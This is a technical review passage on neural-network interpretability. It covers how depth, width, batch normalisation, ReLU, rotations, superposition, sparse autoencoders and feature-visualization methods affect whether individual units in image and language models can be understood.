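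Batch normalisation may still affect what a network learns during training. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with it and found clearly fewer concept detectors than in the ordinary version, although accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against 50.0%). They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to spread a concept over a mixture of units, but they did not test this.

### Why the human study saw little effect of depth

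Zimmermann and colleagues had people do the forced-choice task on nine networks, then averaged the scores within each layer and correlated them with the layer's position. Depth made little difference in most of the networks. The exceptions were the two trained with CLIP, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, where later layers scored much higher. The same two architectures showed much weaker correlations when trained on ImageNet alone.

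The study sampled 84 units per network, each time picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. ResNet-50 has more than 100 eligible layers, so a typical layer's "average" came from one unit, and that unit's score is quite noisy because it is based on only 30 judgements.

Suppose that scores really do rise steadily by 0.10 from the first layer to the last, and that individual units scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 0.15, the figure from the study's pilot. The spread due to depth is then 0.10/√12, or about 0.03, and the correlation between depth and score is

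r ≈ 0.03 / √(0.03² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.19

With 84 units, a correlation has to reach about 0.21 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A study of this size would miss a true correlation weaker than that more than half the time.

If the same trend is averaged within 30 bins of thousands of units each, the scatter between units almost completely disappears, and the correlation between the bin averages and depth comes close to 1. So a correlation of 0.85 across bins is compatible with a very weak one across units. The correlation across bins is evidence that the average drifts with depth, but it doesn't show that a researcher could use a unit's depth to predict whether that unit will make sense. The human result is more relevant for someone choosing units to study.

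The bins also pool very different networks. Many of the 835 networks learned from image collections much larger than the standard ImageNet set before their final training on it, and some started from CLIP. If training on more data makes interpretability rise more steeply with depth, a minority of networks could produce much of the rise in the average curve.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large-scale training may make later layers more interpretable and early layers less so. The pattern appeared in two quite different architectures, which points to training as the cause. However, the CLIP networks differ from their ImageNet counterparts in both the amount of training data and the training task, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

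### Width

In principle, wider layers should be easier to understand. If superposition makes units respond to several unrelated things, adding units should mean that fewer features have to share each one.

The machine scores offer some support for the idea that wider layers are more interpretable. Zimmermann and colleagues sorted layers into five bins by relative width and found a correlation of 0.94 between width and score for convolutional and linear layers. The rank correlation was only 0.70, which could easily arise by chance with five points. For batch normalisation, the correlation was 0.41, or 0.50 by rank. They take this as a hint that designers could make networks more interpretable by adding width rather than more layers, but acknowledge that other factors, such as depth, may vary with width. Later layers are wider in most convolutional networks, so part of the width effect may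 be due to depth.

Directly changing a network's width avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, replaced them with average pooling, and tripled conv5 from 256 units to 768. Accuracy hardly changed, but conv5 had many more unique detectors. In another version, they also tripled conv2, conv3 and conv4 and found more detectors in those layers too. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors. They suggest that AlexNet may have reached the limit of how many concepts it can separate, or of how many help with the task. In either case, most of the extra units must repeat a concept or match nothing on the list, so the number of unique detectors per unit falls.

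In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) trained the same architectures at widths from a quarter of the standard size to four times that size. They counted two kinds of unit that a network could do without. Researchers can remove prunable units with little change to the network's outputs, and the activity of a redundant unit is a weighted sum of the activity of other units in its layer. When the width doubled, the number of at least one of these kinds usually more than doubled. The number of remaining units also grew, but more slowly.

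Wide networks could be harder to interpret, because a prunable unit might represent nothing important to the task and a redundant one might blend several features. To test this, Casper and colleagues made synthetic images for eight units per block in thin and wide versions of ResNet-18 and Inception-v3, a later relative of GoogLeNet. The wide ResNet-18 had 16 times as many units per layer as the thin one, and the wide Inception-v3 had four times as many. They measured how much neighbouring pixels differed and treated smoother images as more interpretable.

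Casper and colleagues compared 16 blocks and modules. The thin network had significantly smoother images in five, the wide network had them in two, and the other nine showed no clear difference. The last block of ResNet-18 and the last three modules of Inception-v3 all favoured the thin network, the opposite of what the superposition argument predicts. But when the researchers repeated the comparison on the images' frequency patterns, two blocks or modules favoured the thin network and two favoured the wide one, and the last Inception-v3 modules no longer stood out. They concluded that width makes a difference in some layers but without a consistent trend.

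Eight units per block is a small sample, and smoothness is a doubtful stand-in for interpretability, since a featureless blur is also very smooth. The experiment doesn't refute the machine-scored result, which used far more units and a measure that agrees well with human judgements. But it does change width while keeping the order and type of the layers fixed, which the machine-scored comparison doesn't. Together, these studies are good evidence that wider layers contain more nameable concepts in total, up to a point, but much weaker evidence that a unit picked at random will be clearer in a wide layer.

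### How layers change during training

In the ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues tracked through training, the early jump in the interpretability score came mostly from the later layers. The early layers hardly improved. They may have had little to gain if many of their units already responded to colour before training. Convolutional and batch normalisation layers generally changed by similar amounts, as one would expect in a ResNet, where batch normalisation follows every convolution.

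The strongly activating images of units whose scores later fell sharply seem to fit the suggestion that complex detectors gradually replace simple ones.

Zhou and colleagues looked for a similar succession in AlexNet's conv5, but found that units did not become texture or material detectors before they became object or part detectors. One unit already responded to snowy mountains after 2,446 training steps, out of 300,000 in a normal run. Some units did change what they detected, including two that detected roads before settling on cars and aeroplanes. This evidence doesn't rule out the explanation for ResNet-50, because the two accounts concern different networks and measures, and an object detector can become harder to recognise without ever having been a texture detector. But it suggests that moving from simple to complex features is not a general rule for single units.

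Further training can also change what a unit responds to. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on the scene photographs in Places. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 kept their concept. Of the 117 that changed, 96 moved to a concept with a similar shape, texture or colour. For example, a unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector, though the visual pattern it responded to may have changed little.

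Three AlexNets that started from different random weights ended up with similar numbers of detectors, so a single run is probably representative. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

### The diversity hypothesis

None of these results explains why understandable features appear in one layer and not another. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposes an answer, based on a study of a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and buzzsaws to collect a coin at the end of each level. The network learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward for success.

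Hilton and colleagues could easily find interpretable features in only the third of the network's five convolutional layers. These features picked out objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies, which the game arranges randomly in each level. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the early layers seemed to have memorised small configurations of coloured pixels. The game also follows a few simple rules, and the late layers responded to mixtures of objects that were hard to interpret.

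From this, Hilton and colleagues formed the diversity hypothesis, that a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. Without varied data, a network can memorise shortcuts instead of learning anything general, and people are unlikely to understand those shortcuts. Diversity can't guarantee an interpretable feature, because the feature also has to be useful for the task, but they expect diversity to be enough very often in practice.

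To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, two networks for each set size. They extracted eight features from each network, and two researchers independently judged how interpretable the features were. A good feature had to pick out the same kind of object consistently, and its effect on the network's estimate of success had to make sense. The table shows results averaged over the two networks and, for interpretability, over the two researchers as well.

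| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

Performance on new levels and interpretability rise together between 1,000 and 10,000 training levels. Below 1,000, performance improves by 11 points while interpretability stays flat or falls. The interpretability judgements are noisy, as the wide range for 100 levels shows. The researchers were also not fully blind, because they could recognise a network that had memorised its levels by its unusually smooth estimate of success. They stopped judging once they thought the trend was clear, which introduces some selection bias. Hilton and colleagues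 call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

The features in the third layer were at least faithful to what the network did. When Hilton and colleagues edited the weights to remove the buzzsaw feature, the agent failed 12.76% of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, and its other failures hardly changed. When they made the buzzsaws invisible instead, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

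The experiment supports a link between diversity and interpretability, but most of the claim about levels of abstraction remains untested. The training sets differed only in the number of level layouts, which is diversity at the level of objects. A full test would also require varying the game's rules and checking whether the late layers became easier to interpret. Hilton and colleagues tried to add diversity at the lowest level by randomizing how objects looked and adding noise to the images, but neither change improved the synthetic images they made for the network's units. They suggest that visual variety may help only if the task requires the network to deal with it. That would make the hypothesis harder to test, because researchers would first have to measure what a task requires.

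A layer's interpretability may depend on how many other layers share the same work, as well as on its position. An earlier design for this kind of network had 12 convolutional layers, with object features spread over several of them and mixed with less interpretable features. Hilton and colleagues cut the number of layers to five, which concentrated the object features in a single layer.

The hypothesis fits some of the results from image classifiers, such as the extra detectors in networks trained on scenes, which contain a greater variety of objects. The CLIP networks' clearer late layers would also fit, if hundreds of millions of captioned images add variety mainly in objects and ideas rather than in edges and colours. But nobody designed these comparisons to test the hypothesis, and they changed the task along with the data.

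*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that varied diversity deliberately, although in language models. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences that follow abstract rules, and varied the number of training examples, the vocabulary size, the number of rules, and how consistently each token played the same role. They found that diverse data drives the formation of attention components that represent a token's role in the rule rather than the token itself. The expected reason, much as for CoinRun, is that varied data makes shortcuts less useful. However, the experiment measured whether one known mechanism had formed, and a network could contain that mechanism while most of its units remained unintelligible.

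## Whether features line up with single units

A layer can contain clear features even if most of its units seem hard to interpret, because a feature doesn't need a unit of its own. At any one position in an image, the activations of a 256-unit layer are a list of 256 numbers, or a point in a space with 256 axes, one for each unit. A feature may lie along an axis or along a slanted direction, such as 0.6 of one unit plus 0.8 of another. Basis alignment is the degree to which the meaningful features lie along the axes.

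Network Dissection, natural exemplars and single-unit feature visualization all examine one unit at a time, so they depend on features lining up with single units. If a dog feature were a combination of 40 units, these techniques would find 40 units that each respond partly to dogs and partly to other things. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the layer had no distinct dog feature.

### Rotating AlexNet

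A network can do its task equally well without basis alignment. Let f(x) be the activations that the early layers compute from an image x, and let g be everything the later layers do, so that the network's output is g(f(x)). Now take a rotation matrix Q, which turns the whole space while preserving lengths and angles, and replace the activations with r = Qf(x). The transposed matrix Qᵀ undoes the rotation, because QᵀQ is the identity. Later layers that compute g(Qᵀr) therefore give

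g(Qᵀr) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

Rotating a layer's activations by an orthogonal matrix Q, then undoing the rotation before the next layer, leaves the network's output the same for every image. If the next layer begins with a weighted sum, multiplying its weights by Qᵀ undoes the rotation without an extra step. But every axis of the rotated layer is a mixture of the original units.

Zhou and colleagues used this equivalence to test whether AlexNet's single units are more meaningful than random mixtures of them. Earlier research had found no difference between the two for high-level units, which would mean that nearly any direction in a layer looks meaningful. Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places, and the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew as the axes turned further. Ten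 more random rotations of a Places network and ten of an ImageNet network also reduced the count.

They then checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They kept AlexNet's convolutional layers fixed and retrained its fully connected layers from scratch, once on the ordinary activations and once on rotated ones. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the ordinary activations and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. So the alignment of conv5's features with its units has almost no effect on classification accuracy, though it makes the units much easier for a researcher to interpret.

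Some of the mixtures looked convincing. The images that most strongly activated one mixture consistently showed heads, but over the whole dataset that mixture matched the head labels less well than the best single unit did. Anyone who judges a direction by its top few images could easily miss the difference between a unit and a random mixture.

### Why ReLU singles out units

Something in AlexNet's design or training must have lined its features up with its units. The most likely cause is ReLU, because it acts on each unit separately. For example, if a rotation turns the values (a, b) of a two-unit layer into (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b), the result depends on whether the rotation comes before or after ReLU.

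| Weighted sums | ReLU, then rotation | Rotation, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (5, −5) | (5, 0), then (3, 4) | (7, 1), then (7, 1) |
| (−3, 4) | (0, 4), then (−3.2, 2.4) | (−5, 0), then (0, 0) |

Later layers can't always repair the damage. If the rotation comes first, ReLU turns the second input into (0, 0), the same output as if the input had activated nothing, so the 4 can't be recovered.

Addition has no such effect. For example, adding the vectors (5, 0) and (0, 5) and then rotating the sum can give (−1, 7), and applying the same rotation to each vector before adding gives the same result. So in a part of a network that only adds vectors, nothing built in distinguishes the unit axes from any others.

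Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of axes can pass through different nonlinear steps. Only reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number can pass through ReLU, and neither mixes units. Without a nonlinear step, any invertible mixture of units can pass through. They checked this on a five-layer image classifier by transforming the weighted sums before a ReLU, freezing the network up to that point and training the rest for another 50 passes through the data. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random reordering and rescaling did.

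This argument explains why the unit axes are special to a ReLU network, but not why they should mean anything to people. It also doesn't imply that features line up perfectly with units. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another with the same design, allowing only reordering and rescaling of units at the join. If both networks had learned the same features and given each one its own unit, accuracy should not have dropped. It dropped by up to 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers tested, and by more at that one. When they allowed arbitrary mixtures of units at the join, the drop almost disappeared. This suggests that much of what the two networks shared was in single units, but that some of it was in mixtures of units.

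Batch normalisation is harder to fit into this account. Zhou and colleagues suspect that AlexNet had fewer detectors with batch normalisation because it "whitens" the activations. Full whitening removes differences in scale between units and correlations between them, so the activations vary equally in every direction. They suggest that whitening makes it easy for training to rotate the axes, with much the same effect as their random rotations.

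But standard batch normalisation rescales each channel separately and does not remove the correlations between them. In the analysis by Godfrey and colleagues, it adds freedom to rescale units but not to mix them. ResNet also uses batch normalisation after every convolution, yet it has the most unique detectors of the networks that Zhou and colleagues compared, though this is partly because it is very wide. Their explanation may still be right about what happens during training, but the evidence for the drop is stronger than the evidence for its cause.

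### Networks with shortcuts

ResNet-50 applies ReLU to the sum at the end of each residual block, whereas ConvNeXt passes the sum on unchanged. To test whether this matters, Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation experiment on both networks and on a ResNet-50 they had trained without the final ReLU in each block. They measured the share of units that met Network Dissection's criterion for interpretability.

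| Network | Where they measured | Share of interpretable units as rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Block output, after ReLU | Falls |
| ResNet-50 without the final ReLU | Block output | Stays flat |
| ConvNeXt | Block output | Rises |
| Both versions of ResNet-50 | Inside a block | Tends to rise |

The two ResNet-50s differ at the block output as the argument about ReLU predicts. However, the networks without a final ReLU had far fewer detectable concepts on any set of axes, so rotation could not reduce the number by as much.

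The rises are more surprising, because without a nonlinear step, single units should be neither better nor worse than random mixtures. One possible explanation is that the share counts repeated detectors. If a few channels with very strong activations responded to something easy to name, a rotation would spread that response over many units, and more of them would pass the threshold even though the layer represented no new concepts. The rise inside ResNet-50's blocks is the hardest for the theory to explain, because two of the three convolutions in each block lead to a ReLU before the addition.

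Shortcuts also tie the axes of different layers together. Each block adds its output to its input channel by channel, so, as Godfrey and colleagues note, reordering the units at one block's output requires the same reordering at every other output the shortcuts connect. A channel therefore keeps the same index across the connected blocks, and each block can add something different to it.

In a transformer, every layer adds to the residual stream, and no ReLU or similar step acts directly on the stream between layers. Rotations should matter much less there, so there is little reason to expect a single number in the stream to have a meaning of its own. There is more reason to expect this of neurons in the fully connected step, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.

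Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, reached a similar conclusion by treating residual blocks as parallel branches that all add to one sum. They expected the units of this sum to respond to unusually many unrelated things, and advised researchers to focus on the units inside the blocks. The rotation results partly support their expectation, at least where no ReLU follows the sum, but they don't support the advice, since the units inside ResNet-50's blocks did no better than random mixtures.

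### How branches and pooling organise features

GoogLeNet's branches limit mixing in a different way, because each channel comes from a single branch. Voss and colleagues found that features of the same kind are often in the same branch, a pattern they call branch specialization.

In GoogLeNet's first Inception block, the 5×5 branch has only 32 of the 256 channels but contains all nine units that distinguish black-and-white from colour. In the next block, the 5×5 branch has 96 of the 480 channels and contains all 30 units related to curves. If features were assigned to channels at random, the probability of all of them falling in the 5×5 branch would be about (32/256)⁹, or 7 in a billion, for the first block and (96/480)³⁰, or 1 in 10²¹, for the second. These probabilities are too low if the researchers noticed the patterns before deciding which categories to count, but chance would be an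 unlikely explanation even after a very large correction.

The 5×5 branches also have larger filters than their neighbours, which might suit them to particular features. Voss and colleagues argue that filter size can't fully explain the specialisation, because the two adjacent blocks contain similar features, yet one 5×5 branch specialises in colour contrast and the other in curves. They suspect a feedback loop in training, in which the early part of a branch develops features that the later part can use, and the later part comes to rely on them.

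Branches may also reveal a grouping that exists without them. GoogLeNet's first two convolutional layers have no branches, but Voss and colleagues found that the main pattern in the weights between them was that colour units connect mostly to colour units, and black-and-white units to black-and-white ones. VGG, which has no branches, could contain the same groups scattered among its channels, where they would be harder to find.

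Pooling has a different effect, which Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) describe in *Weight Banding*. They looked at the weights that connect each unit in the last convolutional layer to the layer before, compressing hundreds of channels into three factors and displaying these as colours. In GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the filters showed horizontal stripes, which means they encode vertical position but little about horizontal position.

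One proposed explanation for the horizontal bands in the last convolutional layer's weights is that global average pooling, which reduces each final activation map to one number, discards information about where things are. The layer would compensate by encoding height, which is informative in photographs because the sky is usually at the top. Rotating the training images by 90 degrees made the bands vertical. Removing the pooling step eliminated them in a simplified network, in GoogLeNet and in ResNet-50, but not in VGG-19, so banding must have at least one other cause.

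| Network | Branch specialization | Weight banding in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Clear in the first two layers, faint later | No |
| GoogLeNet | Clear in several 5×5 branches | Yes |
| ResNet | Usual in very deep versions, with blocks acting as branches | Yes, in ResNet-50 |
| VGG | Has no branches | Yes, in VGG-19 |

Neither pattern is enough to make a unit interpretable. A researcher can reasonably guess that a unit in GoogLeNet's curve branch responds to curves, but the unit could also respond to something else. Banding may make late units slightly harder to describe, because an ordinary concept label will not fully fit a unit that responds to a pattern at a certain relative height. Petrov and colleagues speculate that channels could focus on the relationships between features if the network carried information about position another way, but they did not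 test whether this would make units easier to interpret.

### Superposition

Rotation alone can't explain every unit that is hard to interpret. Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A well-known example, described in Anthropic (2023), is a GoogLeNet unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition.

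Suppose a layer has two units, which can take negative values, and the network has to represent three features. It can place them 120 degrees apart, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The next layer calculates a reading for each feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction and adding up the results. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both active with a strength of 1, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both active features come out at half their true strength.

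A network can store more features than it has units with little interference, as long as the features rarely occur together. But when it stores three features in two units, both units respond to more than one feature, which makes them harder for researchers to interpret. No rotation could give each of these features its own unit, whereas undoing the rotation would do so in a rotated layer that has as many units as features.

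### Sparse autoencoders on image networks

Researchers usually try to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder. It converts a layer's activations e into a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

z = σ(W₁(e − b) + c)

ê = W₂z + b

Here σ is a nonlinear step such as ReLU. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b and c to keep the reconstruction ê close to e while allowing only a few entries of z to be active. Each entry of z is a learned feature, and the corresponding column of W₂ is its direction in the original layer.

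The method assumes that a layer has many more feature directions than units, that these directions are nearly at right angles to each other, and that few features are active at once. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that a set of directions could meet all three conditions without meaning anything to a person.

The evidence from image networks is mixed. The first machine-scored comparison found no systematic gain in interpretability from sparse autoencoders, but people have judged a closely related approach more favourably. In *Local vs distributed representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared single units with features learned from whole layers in three experiments with 560 participants. People found the learned features easier to interpret, especially in the deepest layers, and these features also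 contributed more to the network's decisions. The advantage in deep layers would be expected if basis alignment weakens with depth.

Comparisons like these depend heavily on the choice of measure. Chiaburu and colleagues trained autoencoders on three vision transformers (DINOv2, SigLIP and one trained on labelled images) and scored the features as follows:

1. Divide each image into a grid of patches and have a captioning model describe every patch.
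2. Show a language model the captions and the feature's activations for five strongly activating images, and ask it to explain what the feature responds to.
3. Give a language model this explanation and the captions for five other strongly activating images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in each patch.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

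A user study compared the score with people's judgements. The score did not correlate with any of the standard measures of an autoencoder's quality, including how accurately it reconstructs the activations, how few features are active and how close to perpendicular its directions are. The standard measures didn't correlate with one another either. An autoencoder that does its training task well may therefore be no easier to understand than one that does it badly. The new score is also limited because the language model is given only captions, so a feature that responds to something the captions leave out will look uninterpretable.

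Sparse autoencoders can still reveal structure that is not visible in single units. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) applies them to five of GoogLeNet's later blocks and finds examples of specialization in the 5×5 branches and in one 1×1 branch. Similar features tend to appear in branches with the same filter size from one block to the next. This suggests that filter size matters more than the contrast between the first two Inception blocks implied, although the study gives examples rather than a full count.

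### The return to neurons in 2026

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on single units too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) re-examined the GoogLeNet examples that had persuaded many people, including Cammarata, of superposition. In one, a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog units, supposedly so that later units could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later unit reads this combination. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising MIT Technology Review's coverage of the essay, Cammarata also found that the unit for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both.

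Cammarata also retrained GoogLeNet with architectural improvements developed since 2014, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the units in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the retrained version. Cammarata blames the original result on architectural faults that made the later layers "overflow", and on weak tools that made them look worse than they were.

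This is compatible with GoogLeNet ranking first among 835 networks on the Machine Interpretability Score. The ranking averages over the whole network, so GoogLeNet could rank first even with a poor last layer. The forced-choice task behind the score is also much easier than explaining a unit.

The most direct test of superposition comes from retraining GoogLeNet at many sizes, which differ by a factor of up to 300. If networks combine unrelated features when they have too few units to represent them separately, the smaller versions should have more polysemantic units. Cammarata found that their units were only broader, with one unit for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is strong evidence against superposition as the main cause of GoogLeNet's hard-to-interpret units, provided that other people agree about which units are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay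 a working hypothesis. The retraining also combined several improvements, so the result doesn't show which of them matters most.

Cammarata examined the neurons of the language model Qwen3-32B, treating the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model. Part of this difference comes from what counts as one job. For example, Cammarata regards a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself" as detecting one concept that grew, but a stricter judge could count at least two.

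Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested similar claims in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its fully connected blocks for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these blocks increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others. A language model given a short description of a neuron could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

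Telling strongly activating text from random text is fairly easy, and people's scores on image units fell sharply when researchers replaced the most extreme photographs with more ordinary ones. Tigges and colleagues in effect reply that weak activations matter less, because most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top and bottom 3% of its range. They also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

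The sparsity result varies from model to model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to limit the rise in prediction error to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, where every neuron is available for every token, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%, compared with 7.8% in the Qwen model. Although the share fell as models grew, the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if each neuron is easy to understand, explaining a single prediction may therefore take more work in a larger model.

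Other researchers doubt that being able to understand individual neurons would solve the larger problem. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who led the CoinRun study and now works at the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. His estimate is compatible with Cammarata's figures because a person could describe most neurons individually without knowing how millions of them work together.

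*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines this question through neurons' outputs. A neuron in a transformer's fully connected step adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to prompts about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

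All these language-model results concern neurons in the fully connected step, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron, so they fit the argument from ReLU. They don't imply that single numbers in the residual stream have clear meanings. The new evidence from image networks comes mainly from GoogLeNet and its retrained versions, and no one has yet reconciled it with the rotation results for ConvNeXt and for the inside of ResNet-50's blocks.

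Neurons have also done fairly well in practical tests on language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training anything new. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as using trained methods.

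## Feature visualization on GoogLeNet, VGG and deeper networks

Even when a unit has one clear function, researchers have to find out what it is. In feature visualization, they try to do this by optimising an image to strongly activate the unit. How clear the image looks depends partly on the unit and partly on the optimisation procedure, and a procedure that works well on GoogLeNet can produce little except noise on a ResNet or a vision transformer.

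### How the algorithm works

Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image x, as follows:

1. Start with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and calculate an objective L(x), such as the average activation of one channel over all positions.
3. Calculate the gradient ∇L(x), which gives the rate at which L would rise as each pixel value increases.
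4. Move every pixel a small distance along the gradient, so that x becomes x + η∇L(x), where η sets the size of the step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 hundreds or thousands of times.

The objective can also be a channel's value at one position, the activity of a whole layer, or the score for an output class. For classes, *Feature Visualization* recommends maximising the logit, the raw score, instead of the probability. The network converts logits into probabilities that sum to one, so an optimiser can raise the probability of "goldfish" by lowering the scores of the other 999 classes, without producing an image that resembles a goldfish.

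### Why the raw result is noise

This procedure usually gives an image full of high-frequency patterns, in which brightness changes over only a few pixels. The unit responds strongly to these patterns, but they look like static to a person. Olah and colleagues don't fully understand why they form, but think strided convolutions (filters that move more than one pixel at a time) and pooling are an important part of the cause.

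For example, suppose a filter three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time, covering pixels 1–3, then 3–5, then 5–7. It covers pixels 3 and 5 twice, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. If the filter weights its three pixels equally, the gradient for pixels 2 to 6 is 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. Every step of the optimisation therefore adds fine stripes to the image, although the filter itself has no stripes.

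### Three repairs

One fix is to penalise high frequencies. The optimiser maximises L(x) − λR(x), where R measures roughness and λ sets the penalty's strength. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also discourage edges, which are high-frequency patterns that a unit may respond to.

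Another fix is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each optimization step, so that it has to activate the unit in many slightly different versions. Fine patterns that depend on exact alignment with a filter's grid usually stop activating the unit after such changes, while a dog's ear is still recognizable after moving five pixels to the left.

The third repair changes how the optimiser represents the image. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness, and the Fourier transform, written F, calculates the strength and position of each wave. In natural images, broad waves are much stronger than fine ones. Instead of adjusting pixels, the optimiser adjusts a list of wave coefficients z, which the program multiplies by fixed weights w before converting them back into an image:

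x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

The symbol ⊙ means that each coefficient is multiplied by its own weight, which is larger for broad waves. Plain gradient ascent applies the weight twice, once in the gradient for z and once when converting z back to an image. A wave with a weight of 10 therefore changes 100 times as fast as one with a weight of 1, if the unit is equally sensitive to both. Olah and colleagues also remove the typical correlations between red, green and blue that they measured in the training images.

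This third method still allows high frequencies, because fine detail can build up if the gradient consistently points towards it. In principle, the best possible image doesn't change either. But the optimiser follows a different path and may stop at a different image, so Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also steers it towards more natural images.

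A stronger approach is to search only among images that a separate generative model can produce. The resulting images look the most realistic, but it is hard to tell which details come from the network under study and which come from the generative model.

### Settings chosen on GoogLeNet

For most of their images, Olah and colleagues combined the Fourier method with random transformations and ran 2,560 steps. At each step, they padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, and cropped off the padding. They probably chose these settings because the results looked good on GoogLeNet, the network they used for their demonstrations. If so, some of GoogLeNet's apparent clarity comes from using settings that suit it.

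Feature visualizations of GoogLeNet look good. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows them for channels from the first Inception block to the last. Channels in the first block produce a texture repeated across the image, because each position in the activation map depends on a small region and the objective rewards all positions equally. The textures become more complex in the second block, and recognisable objects such as bookshelves appear later.

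Any belief that GoogLeNet gives clearer synthetic images than VGG rests mostly on impressions. OpenAI's *Microscope* is a public collection of synthetic images for the units of several often-studied image networks, including GoogLeNet and VGG. The images were all made with the same software, so units are easy to compare by eye, but OpenAI built the collection so that researchers could look up and check each other's claims, and it gives no ranking. None of the main experiments on people compared the two networks. Two used only GoogLeNet, one used VGG without GoogLeNet, and the nine-network study left VGG out.

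### What goes wrong on deeper networks

There is better evidence that feature visualization fails on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report that it fails on ResNet50V2 (a revised ResNet-50) and on vision transformers, however many random transformations they apply. They also write that Olah and colleagues needed at least a dozen transformations for VGG, although Olah and colleagues' article lists the six steps above and applies them to GoogLeNet.

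To find the cause, Fel and colleagues made ten synthetic images for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 output classes and averaged the strength of each frequency across them. High frequencies were far stronger in these images than in ImageNet photographs. They did not see this excess with VGG or with LeNet, a much older and smaller network. They suggest that giving low frequencies larger weights no longer works in very deep networks, so high frequencies come to dominate the image.

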